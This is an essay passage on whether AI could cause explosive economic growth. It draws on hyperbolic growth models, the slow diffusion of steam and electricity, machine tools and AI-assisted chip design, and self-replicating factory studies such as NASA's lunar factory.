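*Explosive growth from substitution* acknowledges that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. Labour has far more varied uses than farmland had, so people may remain necessary somewhere in the AI supply chain, in work that complements AI, or in fields such as health care, where demand grows quickly as people get richer. AI could in principle replace most labour and still be too expensive to speed up growth, although the post describes this as very unlikely.

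The post also says that substitution doesn't imply any particular speed. It describes the idea as compatible with AI 2027, a scenario in which a robot-only economy grows very quickly, and with the view that AI is a normal technology that will take a long time to replace workers. It says the idea conflicts with the historical pattern of labour's share of income staying about the same, and with forecasts of an explosion through software alone, because the other capital that AI needs takes time to build up.

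The post overstates the role of substitution away from land when it says that this would have been enough to produce Britain's growth even if productivity had not otherwise grown. Bouscasse and colleagues say that the substitution explains much of the increase, but they still find that productivity growth more than doubled.

In this comparison, workers are in the position of landowners, whose rents grew far more slowly than the economy once coal reduced the need for land. If AI reduces the need for labour in the same way, wages would also lag behind the economy, and a falling labour share of income would be the sign that labour no longer limited growth.

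### A break or a long acceleration

In the fixed-factor argument, the Industrial Revolution is a break with the past. Some economists instead see it as part of an acceleration that had been going on for thousands of years. If they are right, the cause is much older than steam power.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives the standard account of that older cause. More people have more ideas, better ideas let the land feed more people, and those people have still more ideas. Inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it, so a large population benefits more from each one.

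In Kremer's simplest model, land is fixed and people stay at a constant income near subsistence. Technology therefore determines the population. If land's share of income is one third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. Each person is equally likely to invent something, so technology grows at a rate $gp$, where $p$ is the population and $g$ is research productivity per person. With $1-\alpha$ for land's share, putting the two together gives

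$$\frac{\dot p}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

The left side is the population's growth rate, which is proportional to the population itself, so the growth is hyperbolic. In Kremer's data, population growth rises from about 0.0003% a year a million years ago to 0.06% around AD 1 and 2% in the 1960s. He also finds that among societies isolated from each other, those that started with more people advanced faster.

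David Roodman, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a more flexible model to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. In it, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy raised to a power $B$:

$$\frac{\dot y}{y} = s\,y^{B}$$

If $B$ is 0, growth is exponential. If $B$ is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's simplest model. Roodman estimates that $B$ is about 0.55 for world product, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%, and the next doubling takes roughly two-thirds as long. Kremer's theory allows for a value like this if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, because the population growth rate is then proportional to population to the power of about two-thirds.

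If $B$ is above zero, output reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman also built random shocks into his model, so that a plague or an early invention could change the course of an economy. Output still goes to infinity, and starting from 2019, the median date is 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, and takes the result as a sign that growth of this kind is unstable.

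Present growth is already well below the fitted curve. A curve with $B$ at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 must grow at over 6% a year in 2019. But the world economy had taken 19 years to double, which is less than 4% a year.

Roodman also tested whether the Industrial Revolution was a break. For each date, he fitted his model only to earlier data and simulated many possible paths to that date. World product in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those dates included the earlier growth. Three such results in a row would be very unlikely if the industrial era were ordinary variation around a single trend. The four data points since 1990 are all low in the simulated range. The test therefore counts against Roodman's smooth curve in the industrial era.

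AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the period looks almost perfectly on trend when doubling time is plotted against world product on logarithmic scales, but it calls this analysis very crude and offers no considered view. Logarithmic scales make large departures look small, so Roodman's test deserves more weight.

### Garfinkel's objection and Roodman's answer

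Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, rejects the claim that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming to the twentieth century. He agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. His main objection is to the data. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

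The acceleration in Kremer's population table depends on the estimate for AD 1. The table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rises from about 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% afterwards. If the true population in AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth instead slows slightly, from 0.042% to 0.034%.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological estimates based on radiocarbon dates, and found that the better-grounded data sets were weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on the work, accepted that the figures for AD 1 were too noisy to be strong evidence. He found the archaeological argument less convincing, because anyone can fit two separate exponentials to a noisy curve and the supposed turning points fell at different times in different places. He thought that discarding the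 bad data leaves people close to what they believed beforehand.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing too narrow a claim. Rejecting a $B$ of exactly 1 rules out only one version of accelerating growth, because growth speeds up as the economy gets larger whenever $B$ is above zero. This is right about the mathematics, but it doesn't settle whether growth was accelerating before industry. Garfinkel's regression on world population up to 1700 gave a range for $B$ from about −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with both no acceleration and strong acceleration.

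Geography gives some further support for a break. China had perhaps 30 times as many people as Britain, yet the inventions of the period came disproportionately from Britain, which would be odd if population were the main cause. Kremer's partial reply is that ideas spread between countries, so his loop applies to the world as a whole and was never meant to explain why one country is ahead of another. This defends the model, but other causes, such as cheap coal, would then have to explain when and where the Industrial Revolution happened.

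A break seems the better description, mainly because of Roodman's three high values in a row. Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect another explosion than people might think. That follows if the long trend was the reason to expect one. A break weakens the fixed-factor argument much less, because that argument requires only one well-documented break with a known cause. Roodman has also said he is open to the idea that growth came in episodes, and he points out that Hanson's growth modes are episodes too and imply that the next one will be even faster.

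### What changed around 1960

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a curve of world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the date at least partly as a joke. The curve fitted the previous two thousand years well but began to fail almost as soon as they published it. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

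In Kremer's terms, the loop weakened at the step where higher output led to a larger population. As people became richer, they began to have fewer children, and extra income went into living standards, schooling and machines. The change came at different times in different countries, so 1960 is only a rough date for the world.

The loop could not have kept accelerating for ever in any case. Even with unlimited food, people can have only so many children, so a human population can't grow by more than a few per cent a year for long. Machines relieved the shortage of physical labour, but until recently they did not invent anything. Rich countries partly made up for this by putting a larger share of their people into research, but that share can't keep rising indefinitely.

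AI could repair the loop in two places. Machine workers would let owners turn output into labour again. That alone would make growth faster, but it would settle at a steady rate, as in Hanson's AK model. For the growth rate to keep rising, machines would also have to produce ideas fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find.

Roodman gives a simple example of both repairs working together. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. Reinvestment is four times as large in the next generation, so each input rises from 2 units to 6. Tripling all four inputs multiplies output by 9, to 36.

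Robert Solow's growth model, which economists still teach as the standard one, avoids this because in it labour and technology grow at rates that output doesn't affect. That is a fair approximation while people supply the labour, but it would be a poor one if companies could buy workers and researchers with their earnings.

Roodman's example leaves out natural resources. When he adds them to a longer simulation and lets production use them up, the economy takes off and then collapses. He hopes this is unrealistic, since people can switch to other resources when one runs short. But the simulation shows that restoring the loop does not guarantee lasting growth.

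### How slow the first industrial economy was

British economic growth before 1830 was slow by modern standards. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, who revised earlier estimates downward, put growth at around 1% a year between 1760 and 1800 and a little under 2% from 1801 to 1831. The population was also growing quickly, so output per person rose by perhaps 0.5% a year or less.

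Growth was slow at first partly because the new industries were small, as a new growth mode is in Hanson's model. An automated industry that doubled every year would add two percentage points to growth when it made up 2% of the economy, and ten points when it made up 10%. A slow start is therefore compatible with very fast growth later. The start lasts longer when the new sector grows more slowly, and steam-powered industry took far longer than a year to double.

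Wages took even longer to respond. Between 1730 and 1800, the real wages of English building workers fell slightly, although productivity was rising. In other wage series, the stagnation lasts a few decades into the nineteenth century. Historians call this stagnation Engels' Pause, after Friedrich Engels, who argued that the gains of industry were going to the owners of capital. Bouscasse and colleagues think population growth is a better explanation. The population rose by about 45% between 1750 and 1800, and in medieval conditions that would have cut wages by roughly a quarter. Wages then rose more in the 60 years after 1800 than in the previous 200.

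Neither explanation is reassuring about AI. If Engels was right, owners can keep most of the gains from new machines for a long time. If population was the cause, wages stalled because the number of workers grew while land was still scarce. Machine workers could multiply much faster than English families did. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that AI should push wages to zero only if something like natural resources is in short supply. But wages could fall a long way without reaching zero, towards the cost of running a machine that does the same job.

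Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues in *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024) that major technologies spread slowly. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Factories did not use engines widely until more than 50 years later, and steamships and locomotives took about a century. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after Newcomen's engine.

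Crawford attributes the delay mostly to the engines. Newcomen's engine produced a back-and-forth motion that could work a pump but not turn a mill. It burned so much fuel that it was economical only where coal was cheap, such as at a coal mine. James Watt's engines were more efficient and could produce smooth rotary motion, but they were too heavy for a locomotive until engineers learned to use steam at high pressure. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, which had to wait for the internal combustion engine. Buyers of new machinery also had to reorganise work around it, as factory owners later did with electric motors.

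He expects AI to follow a similar course, with large gains that arrive unevenly. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so he guesses that the transition to AI will take decades. He still thinks sustained growth of more than 10% a year is "not-crazy".

Some of his evidence is out of date. In 2024 he could point out that AI had little memory and could barely plan. Less than two years later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. His argument about physical production is stronger, because a capable system still needs suitable machines and sites.

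The length of the delay also depends on when we start counting. Newcomen's engine was a crude first version, and engineers spent much of the following century making it good enough. Researchers have been working on AI since the 1950s, so by that measure decades have already passed. Once engineers had a good locomotive, steam spread quickly. Britain opened its first steam railway between cities in 1830 and had about 6,000 miles of line 20 years later. A reader replying to Crawford on Roots of Progress pointed out that he never says what would count as completing the transition. If it means that no farm still uses horses, decades may be too short, but automated factories could be making most of the world's new machines long before then.

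## Machine tools and computer chips

James Watt had trouble building his steam engine because nobody could make a cylinder round enough to hold steam behind a moving piston. The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved the problem in the mid-1770s with a new boring machine, and then used Watt's engines in his own works. Lathes and computers are later, more direct examples of people using machines to make better machines. Machinists use lathes to make the parts of new lathes, and engineers use computers to design the chips for faster computers. Both processes have continued for decades without producing runaway growth.

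### How a lathe can make a better lathe

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. To cut a screw thread, the tool must also move along the metal at a steady rate, driven by a long master screw called the lead screw. Henry Maudslay, a London engineer, combined a lead screw with a sliding tool holder and interchangeable gears, so one lead screw could cut many different threads. The Henry Ford museum owns one of his lathes, and its *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* gives the lathe's accuracy as several thousandths of an inch.

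If a screw-cutting lathe has an uneven lead screw, every screw it cuts will be uneven too. *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* points out that Maudslay's design could only pass on the accuracy its builder had put into it. Machinists therefore needed a way to cut screws more accurate than the lathe's own lead screw.

One way was to average out the errors in the lead screw. The tool holder grips the lead screw with a nut, and a long nut touches many threads at once, so it moves according to their average position. If each thread is out of place by an independent random amount, a nut that grips 16 threads has a quarter of the error of a single thread, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of threads. The machinist cuts a new screw this way, installs it as the lead screw and cuts another. *Lead screw improvement*, a discussion on an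 internet forum, describes getting a very accurate screw after a couple of rounds. Further rounds stop helping once bending and wear in the rest of the lathe cause more error than the screw does.

Averaging also can't remove an error that all the threads share. If every thread is slightly too wide, the average is too wide as well. Maudslay's remedy, described in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*, was to spread a correction evenly along the screw. But he had to measure the screw against something else to know how large the correction should be.

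A planer, which moves metal back and forth under a cutter to make it flat, raises a similar problem because its own guides have to be flat. Machinists can make flat surfaces without having one to start from, by a method that Weinhoffer (2017), in *The Whitworth Three Plates Method*, sets out step by step. They coat one metal plate with dye, press it against another and scrape away the high spots where the dye rubs off. Two plates are not enough, since a domed plate fits perfectly into a hollow one. With three plates, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the heights by which their surfaces rise above a true plane at a given point. Each pair fits only if its errors cancel:

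$$a+b=0,\qquad b+c=0,\qquad a+c=0$$

The only solution is that all three are zero. (Machinists also turn the plates against each other, to catch twists that would otherwise match.)

In both methods, the extra accuracy comes from comparing and correcting, which skilled people did by hand. Once a workshop had flat plates and a good screw, it could build machines that let less skilled workers make accurate parts quickly. An automated factory would need the same kind of checks, or errors would build up from one generation of machines to the next.

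### An industry that makes machines

In the early nineteenth century, American manufacturers who needed special machinery usually built it in their own workshops. Some of these workshops began selling to other companies, and by the end of the century machine tools were an industry of their own. The economist Nathan Rosenberg, in the standard history of this change, *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, explains it by what he calls technological convergence. Makers of products as different as guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars all had to cut, drill and grind metal to precise shapes. A toolmaker who solved a problem for a gun factory could sell the solution to a sewing-machine factory, so machine-tool firms accumulated knowledge that would otherwise have stayed inside one trade. Thomson, in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, finds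 that many types of firm, not only specialists, invented and sold machine tools.

A better lathe led to better machines of all kinds, but most of those machines went to customers in other industries. If toolmakers had used all their lathes to make more lathes, they would soon have run out of machinists and buyers.

Karl Marx wrote in *Capital* (1867) that large-scale industry could not support itself until it made its machines with machines. While craftsmen built them by hand, the supply of machinery could grow only as fast as a small class of highly skilled workers, who took years to train. He thought Maudslay's sliding tool holder mattered so much because it replaced the hand that held the tool. His argument is quite close to Binder's about robots, with craftsmen as the fixed factor, although Marx still expected workers to run the new machines.

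Samuel Butler went further in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel in which a professor writes a treatise on the evolution of machines. The professor answers the objection that machines can't reproduce because people have to build them by pointing out that red clover can't reproduce without bumblebees, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system. He adds that a complicated machine is more like a society than a single creature, so it doesn't have to copy itself directly. Forethought's network of factories making parts for each other has the same structure. Butler's example also supports the more modest conclusion that machines can't spread without the people they depend on, just as clover that depends on bees can't spread to places without them.

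Of these writers, only Butler imagined machines overtaking people, and he did not say how fast it might happen. Modern comparisons are also looser than they may sound. *Technological change in ICT* (Bresnahan, 2019) applies Rosenberg's ideas about how an industry learns to computing, where knowledge also collected among suppliers of a technology that many industries used. *Industrialization/Computerization Analogies*, a forum post written after the release of GPT-4, compares the computer with the steam engine and advanced AI with the assembly line, but leaves out machine tools. Machine tools are therefore a suggestive precedent for AI that builds its own hardware, and chips are the precedent that AI researchers use.

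### How computers help design chips

Engineers drew the first microprocessors largely by hand. Intel's 4004, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits. A large chip now has tens of billions, far too many for anyone to draw, so engineers leave most of the detail to software:

1. They describe what the circuit should do in a specialised language such as Verilog.
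2. A program translates the description into logic gates, small groups of transistors that each perform one simple operation.
3. Another program decides where each gate goes and how to wire them together.
4. Further programs simulate the design to find mistakes before anyone pays to manufacture it.

A chip's finished layout determines the patterns that a factory prints on silicon. The design software runs on existing chips, and faster chips allow it to handle larger designs, which become the next generation of chips.

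This doesn't make progress speed up, because if the next chip has twice as many transistors, the software has at least twice as much to arrange, and a computer that is twice as fast will finish no sooner than before. Chipmakers also have to develop and test new materials and printing equipment, and a batch of silicon wafers takes months to go through a factory however fast the design software runs.

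### The rising cost of Moore's law

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. This is the original form of Moore's law, and it means growth of around 35% a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They start from an identity:

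$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

If the number of researchers rises 18-fold and the growth rate stays the same, research productivity falls to an eighteenth of its old level. That is a decline of 6.8% a year, which halves productivity about every ten years.

In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by adding up research spending at 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the average pay of highly educated workers. They had to decide how much of each company's research to count, since a company like Samsung makes many other things. Depending on that choice, research productivity fell by a factor of between 8 and 26 from 1971 to 2014. Counting only Intel gives a factor of 347, but this mostly measures Intel's growth, since Intel was a young company in 1971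 with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the decline is overstated if the data miss some research from the early years.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, commenting on an earlier version of the paper that gave a figure of 25 instead of 18, argues that none of this should be surprising, because chips had become some 32 million times as dense and of course the next doubling was harder. This is a fair complaint about the paper's tone, but it isn't an objection to the numbers.

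The decline does look gentler per doubling. Chip density doubled about 21.5 times from 1971 to 2014, so each doubling needed about 14% more research effort than the one before. If the industry had kept its effort at the 1971 level, and each doubling had instead taken 14% longer than the one before, density would have doubled only about ten times by 2014. Chips would have become roughly a thousand times as dense instead of three million times.

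These figures already include whatever help researchers got from computers. Researchers had far better machines and design software in 2014 than in 1971, yet their productivity had fallen. It might have fallen much further without these tools, but the feedback from better computers was too weak to sustain growth by itself. Moore's law continued because companies spent more on research, which they could afford because better chips sold well. The steady pace may also have been partly deliberate, since chipmakers often treated the next doubling as a target.

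AI could change this by supplying the researchers. If chips with twice the capacity could run twice as many AI researchers, and the next doubling needed only 14% more research, progress would accelerate. This is one reason Moore's law appeals to people who expect fast growth. But the argument works only if AI can do nearly all the research and if experiments and factory construction don't delay progress. The research Claude leads at Anthropic is mostly software work, which doesn't depend on building factories.

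### AI systems that design chips

In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described in *Nature* an AI system for chip design that Google later named AlphaChip. It arranges the large blocks of a chip one at a time and learns from a score based on the length and crowding of the wires. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts. Google says it has used AlphaChip to help design several generations of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips it uses to train and run its AI models.

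Other specialists disputed the result. A group that included Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, tested a version of the method and found that older optimisation techniques and commercial software often did better. Google replied that the group had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had given it much less computing power. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because the TPU designs are secret. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it is useful, but weaker evidence that it is better than the alternatives.

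AlphaEvolve is a newer and more general system. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is software that scores each attempt. Language models then propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores the results, and the best correct programs go back into a database as starting points for the next round.

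Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and a follow-up a year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), report these results:

| Task | Reported result | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling work in Google's data centres | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | 2025 |
| A matrix-multiplication routine for training Gemini, Google's main AI model | 23% faster, which cut training time by 1% | 2025 |
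| FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use | Up to 32.5% faster | 2025 |
| An arithmetic circuit for a TPU | Unnecessary bits removed, no figure for the gain | 2025 |
| Deciding what to keep in fast memory | Two days, where people had needed months | 2026 |

Google made all of these measurements itself. Even if they are accurate, Amdahl's law limits the overall gains from speeding up a single routine. If making a routine 23% faster saves 1% of training time, the routine took up only about 5% of that time, so making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than about 5%. Halving the training time would take about 70 separate improvements of 1%.

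The work has nevertheless moved closer to the hardware. Google DeepMind now describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing its next TPUs, and says that one circuit AlphaEvolve proposed was so counterintuitive and efficient that engineers put it into the silicon. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called this "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". No other AI developer in this report claims as directly that chips are helping to build their successors, though Google is promoting its own product. Substrate, a semiconductor manufacturer, has also used AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of how patterns print on silicon.

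Circuits suit AlphaEvolve's method because software can check whether a modified circuit still gives the right answers. Building a chip factory involves few tests that a computer can run thousands of times overnight. People still choose the problem and write the evaluator, so AlphaEvolve automates a search within a process that engineers control.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Whether machines could do without those people is partly a question of logic, which the mathematician John von Neumann studied in the 1940s. One objection was that a machine would need a complete description of itself to build a copy. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on for ever.

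Von Neumann avoided this by using the description twice. He imagined a machine floating in a sea of spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. The machine picks up a part, checks it against the tape, and throws it back if it doesn't match. When it has found and joined all the parts, it has built a second machine with a blank tape. It then copies its own tape onto the blank one without interpreting it, and switches the new machine on. Since the machine copies the tape directly, the tape doesn't need to describe itself. Von Neumann later proved that self-reproduction was possible in a more abstract model, a grid of squares that each change between 29 states according to fixed rules.

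This settles the logical objection but leaves out most of industry. Von Neumann's machine is given finished parts, and its task gets easier as those parts become more complete. A robot that only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished robot could be said to reproduce. A real system would have to make its parts and the machines that make them, which is the problem of closure.

### NASA's lunar factory

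In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group tried to design a factory that could reproduce itself on the Moon. Its report, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), proposed landing a 100-ton "seed", roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried. Robots would pave a site 120 metres across and mine the soil around it. Other machines would extract metals and minerals, make parts and assemble them, all under a roof of solar cells.

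The seed would make 100 tons of its own components in a working year, enough for one copy. The group chose this replication time, along with the mass, and then checked that it was consistent with rough estimates of the equipment and power needed. The replication time is therefore an assumption, and poor evidence for how fast a real factory could double. In the growth table, each working year takes two calendar years. After ten working years, including one to set up, there would be 512 factories if each built its own copies, or about 12,400 if they all worked together on each new one.

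Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into three requirements. The factory must be able to process all the matter it needs, supply its own energy, and provide the information to control the work. It must also make enough of every part, and make it fast enough. Filling a gap may require a new machine, which has new parts of its own. If each part on the list adds $r$ new parts on average, a list that starts with $n$ parts grows to

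$$n(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{n}{1-r}$$

as long as $r$ is below 1. At 0.5 the list doubles, at 0.9 it grows tenfold, and at 1 or above it never ends. The world economy already makes all its own machines, so the list can be finite, but nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

The NASA group did not show that its factory could make everything. Earlier studies of space manufacturing, for factories that did not copy themselves, had put closure at 90–96%. The rest, called "vitamin parts", might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light enough to send from Earth. Freitas and Zachary (1981), writing about the same design, found that the last few per cent also required far more raw material. The factory could get over 90% of its materials, by mass, from 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of output. Getting all of them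 took 45 kilograms for a design that used only 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used the 84 elements of American industry. They suggested that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest.

Later designers have planned for partial closure from the start. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People on Earth would operate it remotely at first, and it would gradually make more of its own parts. By the end, the industry would have a mass of between 156 and 40,000 tonnes. The width of that range shows that the forecast depends mostly on its assumptions.

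A small gap in closure can put a firm limit on growth. If 5% of each new factory's mass has to come from outside, a fixed annual supply of those parts limits construction to 20 times their mass each year. Once the system reaches that limit, construction can speed up only as fast as the supply of outside parts grows.

### Who completed the loop

Machine tools and chips both fail the test of closure by a wide margin. A workshop full of lathes could shape nearly every metal part of another lathe, but it bought its iron from foundries and its coal from mines. Machinists supplied the information by reading drawings, measuring parts and deciding what to correct. The chip industry depends on even more outside suppliers, and design software, however good, can't do their physical work. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and it gets their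 mirrors from Zeiss in Germany.

Decades before today's AI, Freitas and Zachary expected robots to repeat the success of computers. Robots would make robots more cheaply, lower prices would increase demand, and higher demand would pay for more automation, just as computers had helped to make cheaper computers. Their example was a factory that the Japanese company Fanuc was about to open, where robots would make other robots with only 100 supervisory staff. The weakness of the comparison is that computers got cheaper mainly because engineers fitted more transistors onto the same area of silicon. A robot that lifts heavy loads still needs large motors and gears, so automating its assembly can remove the cost of labour but doesn't make the machine smaller.

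AI systems that could replace the machinists and engineers would supply much of the missing information. Supplying the missing materials and parts would take longer, and measuring closure by weight understates that gap. Chips make up a tiny fraction of a factory's mass, but they were among the parts that the lunar factory's designers expected to import, and an automated industry couldn't run its AI controllers without them.

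## The electrification of factories

The first central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, and by about 1883 a few manufacturers were running machines on electric motors. Yet American industry got little extra output from electricity until the 1920s. Writers who expect AI to change the economy slowly often cite this case because the motor worked from early on, but its large benefits took about 40 years to arrive.

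The economic historian Paul David made the case famous. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) responded to a puzzle, named after the economist Robert Solow, that companies had spent heavily on computers but productivity had hardly improved. David suggested that an observer in 1900 could have said much the same about dynamos, which generate electric current and were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

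### From one engine to a motor on each machine

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine usually drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how the power reached them. The engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. Other belts ran to the floors above through holes in the ceiling, which could also let fire spread. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

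Manufacturers moved away from this system in stages:

1. They replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. A textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in its basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms.
2. They gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting, and could shut down one department while the rest kept working.
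3. They put a motor on every machine and took the shafts out. Engineers called this unit drive.

The early stages saved fuel, but fuel was a small expense. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, and fuel accounted for between 0.5 and 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total. Unit drive used even less energy, but the motors cost more. The separate motors often needed five to seven times the combined capacity of group motors, because each had to meet its own machine's peak load, while a group motor only had to meet the average load of its machines.

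Unit drive was worth the money because it let manufacturers rearrange the factory. They could place machines in the order that work passed through them, and move one without disturbing the others. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy parts anywhere in the building. Roofs no longer had to hold up the shafting, so companies could build lighter factories, often with a single storey. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The reports came from manufacturers who had already chosen electricity, so they probably overstate the typical gain, but even a much smaller gain would have exceeded the fuel saving.

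### Why the gains came in the 1920s

By 1904 most observers expected factories to adopt unit drive for nearly all large tools, so ignorance of the method can't explain most of the delay. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute it largely to the old factories, because a steam-powered plant that still worked was not worth tearing down. Cheap electricity also came late. Until about 1909 most factory motors ran on current that the factories generated themselves, and the real price of power from utilities fell substantially only after 1914–1917.

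The table combines Devine's figures for total power with both papers' figures for the electric share. The last column follows from the other two.

| Year | Capacity for driving machinery in US factories (million horsepower) | Share from electric motors | Electric motors (million horsepower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.9 | Under 5% | Under 0.5 |
| 1909 | 18.6 | 25% | 4.6 |
| 1919 | 29.4 | Just over 50% | About 15 |
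| 1929 | 43.2 | 78% | 34 |

These numbers fit the explanation that old plant slowed electrification, since most new capacity was electric well before most total capacity was. Motors accounted for about half of the capacity that factories added between 1899 and 1909, and for more than 90% over the next ten years. In the 1920s, motor capacity grew by more than total capacity did, so manufacturers must have been scrapping engines and waterwheels faster than they installed new ones. Unit drive exaggerates the shift in the 1920s, since it takes more motor capacity to do the same work.

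The productivity gain, when it came, was large. David and Wright measure it by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. In manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause and not a few lucky inventions. Devine reprints estimates by the economist John Kendrick that show where the gain came from:

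| Decade | Manufacturing output | Hours of labour | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | +50% | +30% | +66% |
| 1899–1909 | +58% | +39% | +86% |
| 1909–1919 | +41% | +25% | +71% |
| 1919–1929 | +64% | −5% | +8% |

In the 1920s American factories raised output by almost two-thirds with slightly less labour and only a little more capital. Electricity was probably not the only cause. Before 1914 more than a million Europeans a year had been moving to the United States, but the war interrupted this migration and legislation then ended it. After 1920 real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers hired more selectively and kept their workers for longer. David and Wright think output surged because this change in the labour market coincided with the arrival of the new factories, though the two had largely separate causes. They also find that capital productivity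 rose most in the industries that electrified most, which suggests that electricity contributed but doesn't show how much.

The 40-year delay depended on how long steam-powered factories lasted, when utilities cut their prices, and what American labour cost after the war, so it is a poor guide to the delay for other technologies.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies this kind of history to AI. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the economy only as fast as people and organisations adapt, which may be much slower than the models' rate of improvement. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

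The argument of *AI as Normal Technology* depends on separating invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan, in slides of the same title, uses programming as the example. The language model is the invention, and a code editor built around it is the innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and ends with a larger adaptation, in which people might come to expect software made for them personally. A discussion published online by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, says this last stage takes the longest because whole industries and sometimes laws have to change, and uses the electrification of factories as its example.

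Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI in safety-critical and other high-stakes work to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organisations and regulators can adapt only so quickly. They also give little weight to benchmark and exam scores, which measure progress in methods much better than they measure whether a product is useful. Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that people can now get a new AI tool instantly but still need time to fit it into their work, much as a factory owner who had bought an electric motor still had to move the machines.

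Anthropic's records from 2026 partly test the forecast that AI adoption would take decades. The share of the company's research and development led by Claude rose to 26% within six months. Electric motors in factories took about ten years to make a similar rise, from under 5% to 25%. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. A forecast of decades would have been badly wrong for this kind of work.

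The same company also shows why output can grow more slowly than adoption. METR measured a much smaller speed-up than employees had reported, and human code review had become the bottleneck. A manufacturer who put motors on half the machines and left them in their old rows would have had a similar problem, because the slower machines would have held up the faster ones.

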